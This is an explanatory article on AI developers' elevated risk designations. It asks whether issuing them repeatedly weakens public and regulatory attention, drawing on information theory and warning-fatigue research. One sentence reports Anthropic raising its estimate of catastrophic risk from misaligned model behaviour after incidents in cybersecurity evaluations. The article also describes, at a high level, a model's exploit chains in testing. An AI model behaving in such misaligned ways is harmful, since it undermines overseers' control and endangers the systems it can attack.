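# Declining public and regulatory attention to repeated elevated AI risk designations

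## What an elevated risk designation is and how common it has become

An elevated risk designation is an AI developer's published statement that one of its models has reached an upper tier of the company's risk framework, or that the developer cannot rule out that it has. The tiers concern severe harms such as biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began issuing these designations in 2025. By late 2026, the designations had become an ordinary part of a major release.

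A designation commits the developer to extra safeguards and serves as a warning to everyone else. People may pay less attention to warnings that come with every new product. Whether that has happened is unclear, since several designations in 2026 drew strong reactions.

### Who gives the rating, and on what evidence

A frontier AI risk framework is a developer's policy for its most capable ("frontier") models. It lists the dangerous abilities the developer tests for, sets a threshold for each, and commits the developer to certain steps when a model crosses one. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning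 the ability to speed up AI research itself. OpenAI tracks a category only if it can identify a plausible path to severe harm and measure the ability behind it. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI rates its own models. An internal panel of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the level of safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. No government or independent body has a vote, although outsiders supply some of the evidence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested early versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, with the biological content filters switched off. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), SecureBio concluded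 that the model could substantially help some actors, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but that the model's judgement had important limits.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and ratings, and these cards show how much interpretation goes into assigning a tier. For the biology rating in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and set a bar for each based on how human experts performed. Astra scored about 56% on virology problems, against a bar of 31%, and 48% on spotting errors in unpublished lab protocols, against a bar of 36.4%. On a similar test built from published protocols, it scored 41%, below the bar of 54%. The fourth test covered hands-on knowledge that scientists rarely write down. Astra scored 63% against a bar of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI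 counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating what the model knows, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI rated Astra High because it passed three of the four tests.

The cyber evidence is more direct. To rule out the top tier for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the model a large computing budget and had it attack widely used, well-defended software. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity against any of the projects in their standard configurations. Astra, tested later that summer, did far better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the older test material in training, so it built a new benchmark from 20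 recently disclosed browser-engine flaws. While working on that benchmark, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

A strong evaluation result can establish that a model has an ability, but a weak result is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because better tools, longer runs or further training might bring out more. OpenAI therefore describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

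### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in a category when its abilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical when they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks today. It can do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can find and build working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. A model is also Critical if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy of attack against hardened targets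 from start to finish.

The other two categories follow the same pattern. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle of a biological threat by itself once connected to the right equipment. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024.

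OpenAI has not always described the tiers in the same words. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) described High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to assist with complex and stealthy intrusions. That is close to the framework's definition of Critical, which also requires breadth and the absence of human help. A reader who learned the term "High" from that post could reasonably have wondered, nine months later, how Critical was different.

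OpenAI's duties grow with the tier. Before it releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity, it must have safeguards against misuse that meet a set standard, and it must protect the model against theft while still developing it. Before using a High cybersecurity model at large scale inside the company, it must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. A model rated High in self-improvement requires only the protection against theft. At Critical, the duties begin during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

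OpenAI can therefore still release a model it rates Critical. On 1 September 2026, after delaying parts of Astra's development, it announced that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. In the same post, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the public launch two days later, described Astra as both the first model to reach Critical and the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

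### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's levels

Anthropic's best-known label, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), refers to a set of safeguards, whereas OpenAI's labels refer to abilities. Some of the safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft, and the others limit misuse of the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirming through a further assessment that the model did not need stronger ones. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

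The label has since become less prominent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, centers on periodic Risk Reports and covers the safety levels in an appendix. Two months later, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of those reports.

The newer vocabulary appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model has "CB-1" capabilities, which means it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of "CB-2", the point at which a model could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.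 These levels roughly correspond to OpenAI's High and Critical in biology. In the card's summary, Anthropic called the model's cyber abilities the strongest of any model it had released, but did not place them in a tier that could be compared with OpenAI's. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, an increase that does not appear as a change of tier.

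Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no measures to reduce that risk. The company also sets lower alert thresholds so that its tests give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

### Ratings given because the developer cannot rule the danger out

Many elevated designations are precautionary. The developer cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, so it acts as if the model does. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. Two months later, OpenAI took the same position on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology.

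The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do and the possible harm is mass death, a developer that waits for proof will sometimes wait too long. Unneeded safeguards lead to some refused requests and use some computing power, but these are small harms by comparison.

Uncertainty about a rating becomes a problem when it is never resolved. In July 2026 OpenAI explained its High biology rating for GPT-5.6 by noting that the model had scored above the thresholds on three of four evaluations, that two of them might be saturated (too easy to tell strong models apart), and that laboratory studies might still change the conclusion. In September it explained Astra's rating in almost the same words. More than a year after the first High rating in biology, the designation was still provisional and rested partly on tests that OpenAI was considering retiring.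 Such a rating does little to help a reader judge whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's.

Astra's cyber rating shows that a precautionary designation can also be the first step towards a firm one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities. The company made the designation firm twenty-five days later.

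In December 2025 OpenAI said that, as a precaution, it would plan and evaluate "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels of cybersecurity capability". Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, a common form of hacking contest, had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

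### The record since May 2025

The table lists the main designations by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published the card for the most recent release, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted its ratings in full in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), one of his regular newsletter reviews of such cards, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the same ratings.

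| Date | Developer | Model | Designation | New at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution | First model under ASL-3 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | High in biology, as a precaution | First High in biology |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI | All coming models | Planning as though each could be High in cybersecurity | A planning rule, not a rating |
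| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | First High in cybersecurity |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Instant | High | First of the fast "Instant" models at High |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High in cybersecurity and biology | No new tier or category |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra, before release | "Cannot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity | First possible Critical |
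| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra | Critical in cybersecurity; the card of 3 September adds High in biology | First Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, below CB-2 | Same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 |
| 22 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High in cybersecurity and biology | No new tier or category |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology; Astra also High in self-improvement | First externally deployed model at High in self-improvement |

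OpenAI says it first rated a model High in cybersecurity in February, and its GPT-5.6 card lists GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking as earlier models with that rating. Some secondary accounts instead call GPT-5.6 Sol the first. OpenAI had published the GPT-5.6 ratings in a preview card on 26 June, so they were not new in July.

Nearly every launch in this period was a first of some kind. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model rated High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model to launch with protections for that level, and GPT-5.5 Instant was the first fast model at that level. In July OpenAI wrote that smaller and faster members of a model family had received a High rating for the first time, which is true only if GPT-5.5 Instant does not count as such a model. Each first was narrower than the one before, until Astra reached a new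 tier in August and September.

Elevated designations are easiest to count across OpenAI's numbered flagships. Counting only the most capable model in each release, OpenAI released nine from August 2025 to November 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. All nine were rated High or above in at least one category. The first three had that rating only in biology, and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, issued for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, described the safety approach as largely the same as for GPT-5. Only GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached a new tier or category. The other six had a rating that an earlier OpenAI product had already received.

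Ratings for smaller models add to the repetition. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 cover eight models released within just over four months. Across all categories, these models received 17 ratings of High or Critical, two of which were new in tier or category. OpenAI published four of the ratings, for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in an appendix to Astra's card.

Anthropic's releases are hard to count in the same way, because the company changed the terms it used partway through. It kept ASL-3 safeguards on its leading models through the rest of 2025. In 2026 it began describing what a model can do and selling that model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement of 9 June, warned that without safeguards the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity could cause serious damage. Fable, the public version, therefore passes queries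 on some topics to a weaker model, while Mythos went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). These launches clearly belong to the same pattern of warnings, but counting all of Anthropic's releases together would mix sets of safeguards with levels of ability.

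Every recent OpenAI flagship model has had an elevated designation, so a reader now learns almost nothing from the fact that a new one has it too. A higher tier, an added category, or a change from "cannot rule out" to "reaches" can still be informative, but a reader needs some knowledge of the earlier ratings to notice it.

### Attention and scrutiny

Attention to a risk designation and scrutiny of it can each occur without the other. Attention means noticing the designation, and it shows up in news coverage, online mentions and polls about what people worry about. Scrutiny means acting on it by questioning the developer, testing the model, demanding documents or imposing conditions. A designation can be in the news for a week without anyone asking to see the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6's safeguards before release, and that was scrutiny whether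 or not any newspaper mentioned it. A fall in news coverage is therefore weak evidence that scrutiny has stopped.

Measuring attention to a rating takes different evidence for journalists, the public, regulators and the developers' own staff. Journalists can be assessed on whether they report a rating and whether they explain what changed. The public's main contribution is attention, which surveys can measure, though concern about AI in general is not the same as awareness of a particular rating. Regulators have to be judged by how they use their powers. The developers' own staff are the hardest to observe from outside, but they see a rating before anyone else and are the only people who can act on it while the model is still in development.

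## How repetition alone weakens a warning

Repetition can weaken a warning even when every warning is accurate. A label given to almost every model carries little information. People also respond less to anything they have encountered many times, even when it is still informative. Psychologists call this habituation. The loss of information can be calculated, while the evidence for habituation comes from experiments, mostly on computer users who saw several warnings a day.

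### How much information a label carries

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures the information in a message by how unexpected the message is. This measure, called surprisal, is −log₂ p bits for a message with probability p. Surprisal is 3.3 bits for a message with a 10% chance of arriving, 1 bit for one with a 50% chance, 0.15 bits for one with a 90% chance, and zero for one that is certain to arrive.

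Entropy is the average surprisal over all the messages that might have arrived. For a label with two values, such as "High" and "not High", where a share p of models is High, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When half of all models are rated High, the label carries 1 bit of information, the maximum for a two-way label. At 90% it carries about 0.47 bits, and at 100% it carries none. Most of the 0.47 bits comes from the one model in ten without the label, so once High is the normal rating, readers learn more from a model that lacks it than from one that has it.

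All nine of OpenAI's recent flagship models received an elevated rating, so by this measure another one gives no information to a reader who expects the pattern to continue. Three of the nine reached a new tier or category, so learning whether a flagship did so gives about 0.92 bits on average.

### What a High rating implies about the model

Entropy measures how uncertain a reader was about the label before seeing it. A regulator cares more about the model that received the label, and the loss of information about that model can be much larger.

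Suppose that 10% of frontier models need some action from outside the company, such as an independent test or a condition on release, and that developers rate 99% of those models High. Developers also correctly rate some of the other models High, because a model can have High abilities and safeguards good enough that nobody outside needs to step in. The table shows the results for 1,000 frontier models when High ratings are fairly selective and when they are routine.

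| Among 1,000 models | 20% of the others are High | 90% of the others are High |
|---|---|---|
| High, and need outside action | 99 | 99 |
| High, and do not need it | 180 | 810 |
| Chance that a High model needs outside action | 35% | 11% |
| Chance that a model without the rating needs it | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Before seeing any rating, the regulator should put the chance at 10%. A High rating raises that to about 35% if ratings are selective, which might well justify a closer look, but only to about 11% if they are routine. Developers caught the same 99 models in both cases, but the routine High rating is weaker evidence because so many other models also received it.

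When a High rating goes from selective to routine, the entropy of the label falls by about half, from 0.85 to 0.44 bits. The mutual information between the label and the need for outside action, which measures how much the label reduces uncertainty about that need on average, falls by a factor of twenty, from about 0.20 bits to 0.01. Counting how many models are rated High therefore understates how much information a regulator loses when the rating becomes routine.

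These percentages are invented, and nobody knows what share of frontier models needs outside action, but the general point does not depend on them. By Bayes' rule, a rating multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by the ratio of how often dangerous models receive it to how often other models do. In the table, that ratio is about 5 when the rating is selective and 1.1 when it is routine.

### Why a reader may reasonably skip the label

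A system card is free to read, but reading it takes time that an official or reporter could spend on something else. The economist Christopher Sims built a theory around this kind of limit. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled people who can take in and act on information only at a limited rate. Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, described people dividing this capacity among all the things they are uncertain about. They leave some freely available information unused because taking it in uses some of that capacity.

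Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the theory, set out the choice formally. A person first decides what to pay attention to and then decides how to act. She chooses both to maximize

E[U(y, x)] − λ I(y; x)

Here x is the true state of the world, y is her action, and U is how well the action turns out. I is the mutual information between x and y, and λ is the penalty on attention per unit of information. She should therefore never use attention to distinguish two signals that would lead her to the same action.

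If examining a model takes resources worth a fifth of the harm an official would prevent when the model needs action, examining it is worthwhile only when the chance that it needs action exceeds 20%. In the selective case, that chance is 35% for High models, so she examines them and leaves the rest alone. In the routine case, it is 11% for a High model and 1% for any other. She examines neither, so the rating makes no difference to her decision and she makes no error in skipping it.

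The result depends on the stakes. If the effort of examining a model were only a twentieth of the harm it might prevent, the official would examine High models even in the routine case, and the rating would be useful again because she could use it to identify the few models to skip. Maćkowiak and colleagues list as a general property of the theory that people respond more to the true state of the world when the stakes are higher or information is easier to get.

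A reader who is right to skip most ratings can still miss an important one. In rational inattention theory, people give more attention to things they are more uncertain about, and someone with a strong enough expectation may consider only one course of action. An official who is sure that the next card will contain another High rating may not open it, and would then miss a Critical rating. Maćkowiak and colleagues say the theory explains when policymakers prepare too little for rare events such as a financial crisis or a pandemic. The official's choice can be sensible given what she knew, but it may still harm other people.

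The theory applies better to attention than to scrutiny. Sims distinguished information that is free but takes effort to absorb from information that somebody has to produce. His examples were a clinical trial, a focus group and stepping outside to see whether it is raining. If two answers were equally likely beforehand, each of these yields exactly one bit of information, but they take very different amounts of money and effort. Reading a rating takes little effort, like checking the weather, while testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities is closer to running the trial. A regulator may therefore stop reading ratings but still run tests, or read every rating but have no budget for testing.

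### A constant label can still be true

A High rating can still be accurate when every system receives it. Every drum in a radioactive waste store carries the same hazard symbol. The symbol doesn't show which drum is most dangerous, but that is no reason to think the drums are safe.

The table held the share of models needing outside action at 10%, but High ratings may have become more common because the models became more dangerous. Suppose half of models now need outside action, and 90% of the others are still rated High. A High rating then raises the chance that a model needs action from 50% to about 52%. The rating adds almost as little information as in the table's routine case, but the chance is nearly five times as high.

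A reader in that position should worry more about frontier models in general and react less to each new rating. The weaker reaction can look like complacency from outside. If a newspaper covered the first High rating at length and the sixth in one line, its editors may have lost interest, or they may have accepted that all the leading models are High. The overall level of coverage and oversight is a better guide to which happened than the reaction to any one release. If that level rose while reactions to individual releases shrank, readers had absorbed the warning.

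### Habituation to computer warnings

In the usual account of habituation, the brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first encounters it, then automatically compares each later encounter with that model. If the two match, the response weakens. If something has changed, the response recovers. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) argued in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that people who ignore repeated computer warnings are therefore showing an involuntary response of the nervous system rather than carelessness.

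Researchers at Brigham Young University have measured how repetition weakens security warnings, the boxes that appear when a website or program looks unsafe. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling. The team also designed "polymorphic" warnings, whose appearance changes each time. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) tested them on 25 people in the scanner and on another 80 at their own computers, using mouse movements as a stand-in for attention. People habituated less to the changing warnings in both experiments.

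Those experiments could not show what happens over days. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people while tracking their eyes, at the same hour on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 260 images, 160 of them warnings, for three seconds each. Half the warnings always looked the same. The others appeared with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers mixed in new pictures of ordinary software every day to separate habituation from tiredness.

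Attention fell both within each session and across the week. Participants rested their eyes on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a session, this number fell by about 0.31 with each showing of a fixed warning and about 0.20 with each showing of a changing one. A night without warnings restored only part of the response, and by the fifth day the scans no longer showed a significant recovery.

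A person who looks less at a warning may still recognize it at a glance and obey it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment with 102 students, who used their own phones for three working weeks. Each day the students had to install and rate three apps from an online store that, unknown to them, the researchers had built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these four permissions and knew they might lose their course credit if they approved too many risky apps.

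The students saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day. One group's warnings always looked the same, while the other group's kept changing. Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with unchanging warnings rejected 55%, and the group with changing warnings rejected 76%. In a survey at the end, the students rated their concern about the four risky permissions at an average of 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Many had installed apps that requested these permissions while still considering them dangerous.

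The experiment does not completely isolate habituation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty, a separate cause of declining trust. Vance and colleagues acknowledged this, but answered that it was equally true of both groups. Their answer accounts for the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, because only the appearance of the warnings differed, but it doesn't explain why the students with changing warnings also became less careful, by 11 points.

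A habituated person can also miss a change in a warning's meaning that someone practising rational inattention would want to know about. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which users saw the same message many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

### Repeated reminders in primary care

Medical software gives doctors and nurses so many alerts that "alert fatigue" has become a standard explanation for why they dismiss most of them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined two possible explanations for this fatigue. One was overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts, many of them useless, and cannot spare the effort to pick out those that matter. The other was desensitization, in which an alert loses its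 effect as people get used to it.

The study used records from 112 clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats that the clinician had already seen for the same patient in the same year.

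Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that clinicians would accept a reminder, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so workload did not explain the decline. Drug warnings followed a similar pattern, but it is less certain because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the rate almost no room to fall.

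To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six new reminders from the month each was introduced. If clinicians were getting used to them, acceptance should have started high and then declined. Only one reminder showed this pattern, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and its decline probably came from patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

This result fits loss of information better than habituation. A second reminder about the same patient rarely contains anything new, and clinicians seem to have treated it that way. They dismissed 88% of repeats when they had dismissed the first reminder, and 52% when they had accepted it.

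But six reminders are not many, and the clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 a year. Ancker and colleagues noted that this exposure may have left little room for further desensitization. Clinicians may already have been used to a new reminder because it looked so much like the old ones. The study was also observational, and the researchers counted repeats as uninformative without checking each one. Some of the dismissals were surely good medical decisions. Earlier work on the number of alerts is also mixed. A well-known review cited by Ancker and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts clinicians received and the share they overrode.

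### From daily alerts to a designation every few weeks

The students in the field experiment each saw about 71 permission warnings in three weeks. At the pace of OpenAI's flagship releases, a reader would need about ten years to see that many designations. The scanner experiment resembles a regulator's work even less, since its participants saw 160 warnings a day for three seconds each.

In the field experiment, a break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would heed the next risky warning, although the estimate is imprecise. Officials and reporters go for weeks between major designations, and they respond by reading, talking to colleagues and deciding what to do, rather than by tapping a button on a phone. The fast, involuntary habituation seen in the laboratory is therefore unlikely to explain much of their behavior.

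Ancker and colleagues describe two slower-paced studies that are closer to the case of repeated AI risk designations. In one, doctors received alerts in patients' records asking them to refer people to a clinical trial, and their response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In the other, a randomized trial, Baseman and colleagues sent public health messages by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%, which would reduce an even chance of remembering to about 37%. So repetition can matter over months and at rates of a few messages a week. Neither study shows whether people had become habituated or had decided that the messages were not worth their time.

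The relevant rate may also be higher than the rate of flagship releases. A technology reporter has to divide attention among safety ratings, product launches, incident reports and warnings from researchers. Timing adds to the problem. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared just as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. A system card released on launch day reaches reporters at a similar moment, when most of them are trying to find out what the new model can do.

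The loss of information applies fully to AI risk ratings, because it depends on the share of models that receive a given rating, not on how often ratings are issued. If every flagship model is rated High, the label is equally uninformative whether OpenAI releases one a week or one a year.

The two mechanisms imply different reactions to a changed rating. Readers who skipped High ratings because they carried no news should have paid attention to Astra's Critical rating in September 2026, if they heard of it. Habituated readers might have missed the change if it came in a familiar format. OpenAI announced the Critical rating in separate posts, so a strong reaction to it fits both mechanisms. GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in self-improvement is a better test, because it was new but appeared in a card alongside two ratings that the previous Astra already had.

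## How warnings followed by no visible harm lose credibility

Habituation weakens people's response to warnings whether or not they are accurate. The cry-wolf effect depends on the source's record, with people responding less because the harm it seemed to warn of did not arrive the last few times. Someone who has read that a dozen AI models were rated High, and has seen no engineered epidemic or crippled power grid, may therefore trust the next rating less. Several laboratory experiments have produced the effect, though it is sometimes small, and studies of real emergencies have had mixed results. It is also unclear how much a year without visible harm should count against an AI rating, because the rating describes what a model can do and does not predict what people will do with it.

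### False alarms in the laboratory

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) reported the experiments that later studies of the effect usually cite. He varied the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and what people could do to protect themselves. He also tried to restore a source's credibility by explaining what had caused its false alarms.

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how the reliability of alarms affects people's responses. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students responded at a rate close to the share of alarms that were real, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10% followed an all-or-none strategy. Matching works badly when people cannot tell real alarms from false ones. If a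 quarter of the alarms are real, someone who answers a quarter of them at random will miss, on average, three out of every four real emergencies.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether a source can regain people's trust by issuing fewer false alarms. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full design. The 388 participants, mostly students, each ran an imaginary road-maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Every night they saw a temperature forecast and chose between salting the roads for $1,000 and risking a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. All but a control group also received advice from a computer program. The researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before the program advised salting.

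| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | Nights it advised salting | Share of that advice that was a false alarm | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance (1.00 = advice had no influence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose only slightly as false alarms became rarer, and people given the rarest advice were no more likely to follow it. Among participants who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling people the probability of freezing along with the advice had more effect. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. Even in the best case, more than half of the advice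 was a false alarm, so the experiment cannot show how people treat a source that is nearly always right.

The best threshold for salting was a 20% chance of freezing, because salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze carried a $5,000 penalty. A program that followed this rule perfectly still gave false alarms 64% of the time. In an earlier version of the task with similar odds, participants followed sound advice for an average of three nights before giving up on it.

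### Hospital alarms and hurricane evacuations

Some of the closest measurements outside the laboratory come from hospitals. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, and compared that time with how many of the patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

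In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more. On the general ward, the median did not rise steadily, but the slow responses became much slower. Nurses had answered three quarters of the alarms within 18 minutes in the group with the fewest such alarms and within 58 minutes in the group with the most.

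The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was, and only 27 alarms fell into the noisiest intensive-care group. Workload probably explains part of the result. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and colleagues, 2017) followed up at the same hospital and found that the average response time was over ten minutes and fewer than 1% of alarms needed action. Nurses caring for a single patient were among the fastest to respond, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*.

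Evacuation orders are rarer, and ignoring one can be fatal. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents less than two weeks after Fran. Their paper, *Crying Wolf* (1998), reports that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran.

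Hurricane Fran was the stronger storm, so the rise in evacuations does not rule out some harm from the earlier false alarm. About three quarters of people made the same choice both times. The reasons people gave are better evidence. Asked about the next hurricane, 21% said they would stay, most often because they believed their homes were safe. Only a few of them mentioned the storms that had missed. Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor role in decisions to evacuate.

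Only 6–8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source of information, compared with 15–18% who named the Weather Channel. Dow described a significant loss of credibility for government officials, but the survey was taken after both storms, so it cannot establish that the false alarms caused the loss. Residents kept responding to hurricanes but relied on sources other than officials for information about the danger. People could treat AI the same way, staying worried about it while paying less attention to developers' own risk ratings.

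Other field evidence is just as divided. LeClerc's review of earlier work includes one study in which false alarms contributed to decisions to stay put, and another in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again. In a briefing note on false alarms and near misses, the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) concluded that warnings about hazards with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective at prompting people to act. It also advised that agencies issuing warnings can reduce scepticism by being open.

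AI risk ratings are closer in frequency to hurricane warnings than to bedside alarms, which is some reason to expect a weaker loss of credibility. But coastal residents can check a hurricane warning by following the storm on television and looking at the sky. Most readers of a system card have no similar way to check whether a model can build a zero-day exploit, so they have to rely more on their opinion of the company.

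### What a false alarm would be for an AI rating

A hurricane warning is about an event, and within a few days everyone knows whether it happened. People often hear an AI developer's risk rating as a prediction of disaster, but the rating is about what a model can do, so different evidence would be needed to refute it.

| What the developer states | What would show it to be wrong | What would not |
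|---|---|---|
| The model reaches High | Better tests show that it lacks the ability | Nobody has used the ability to do harm |
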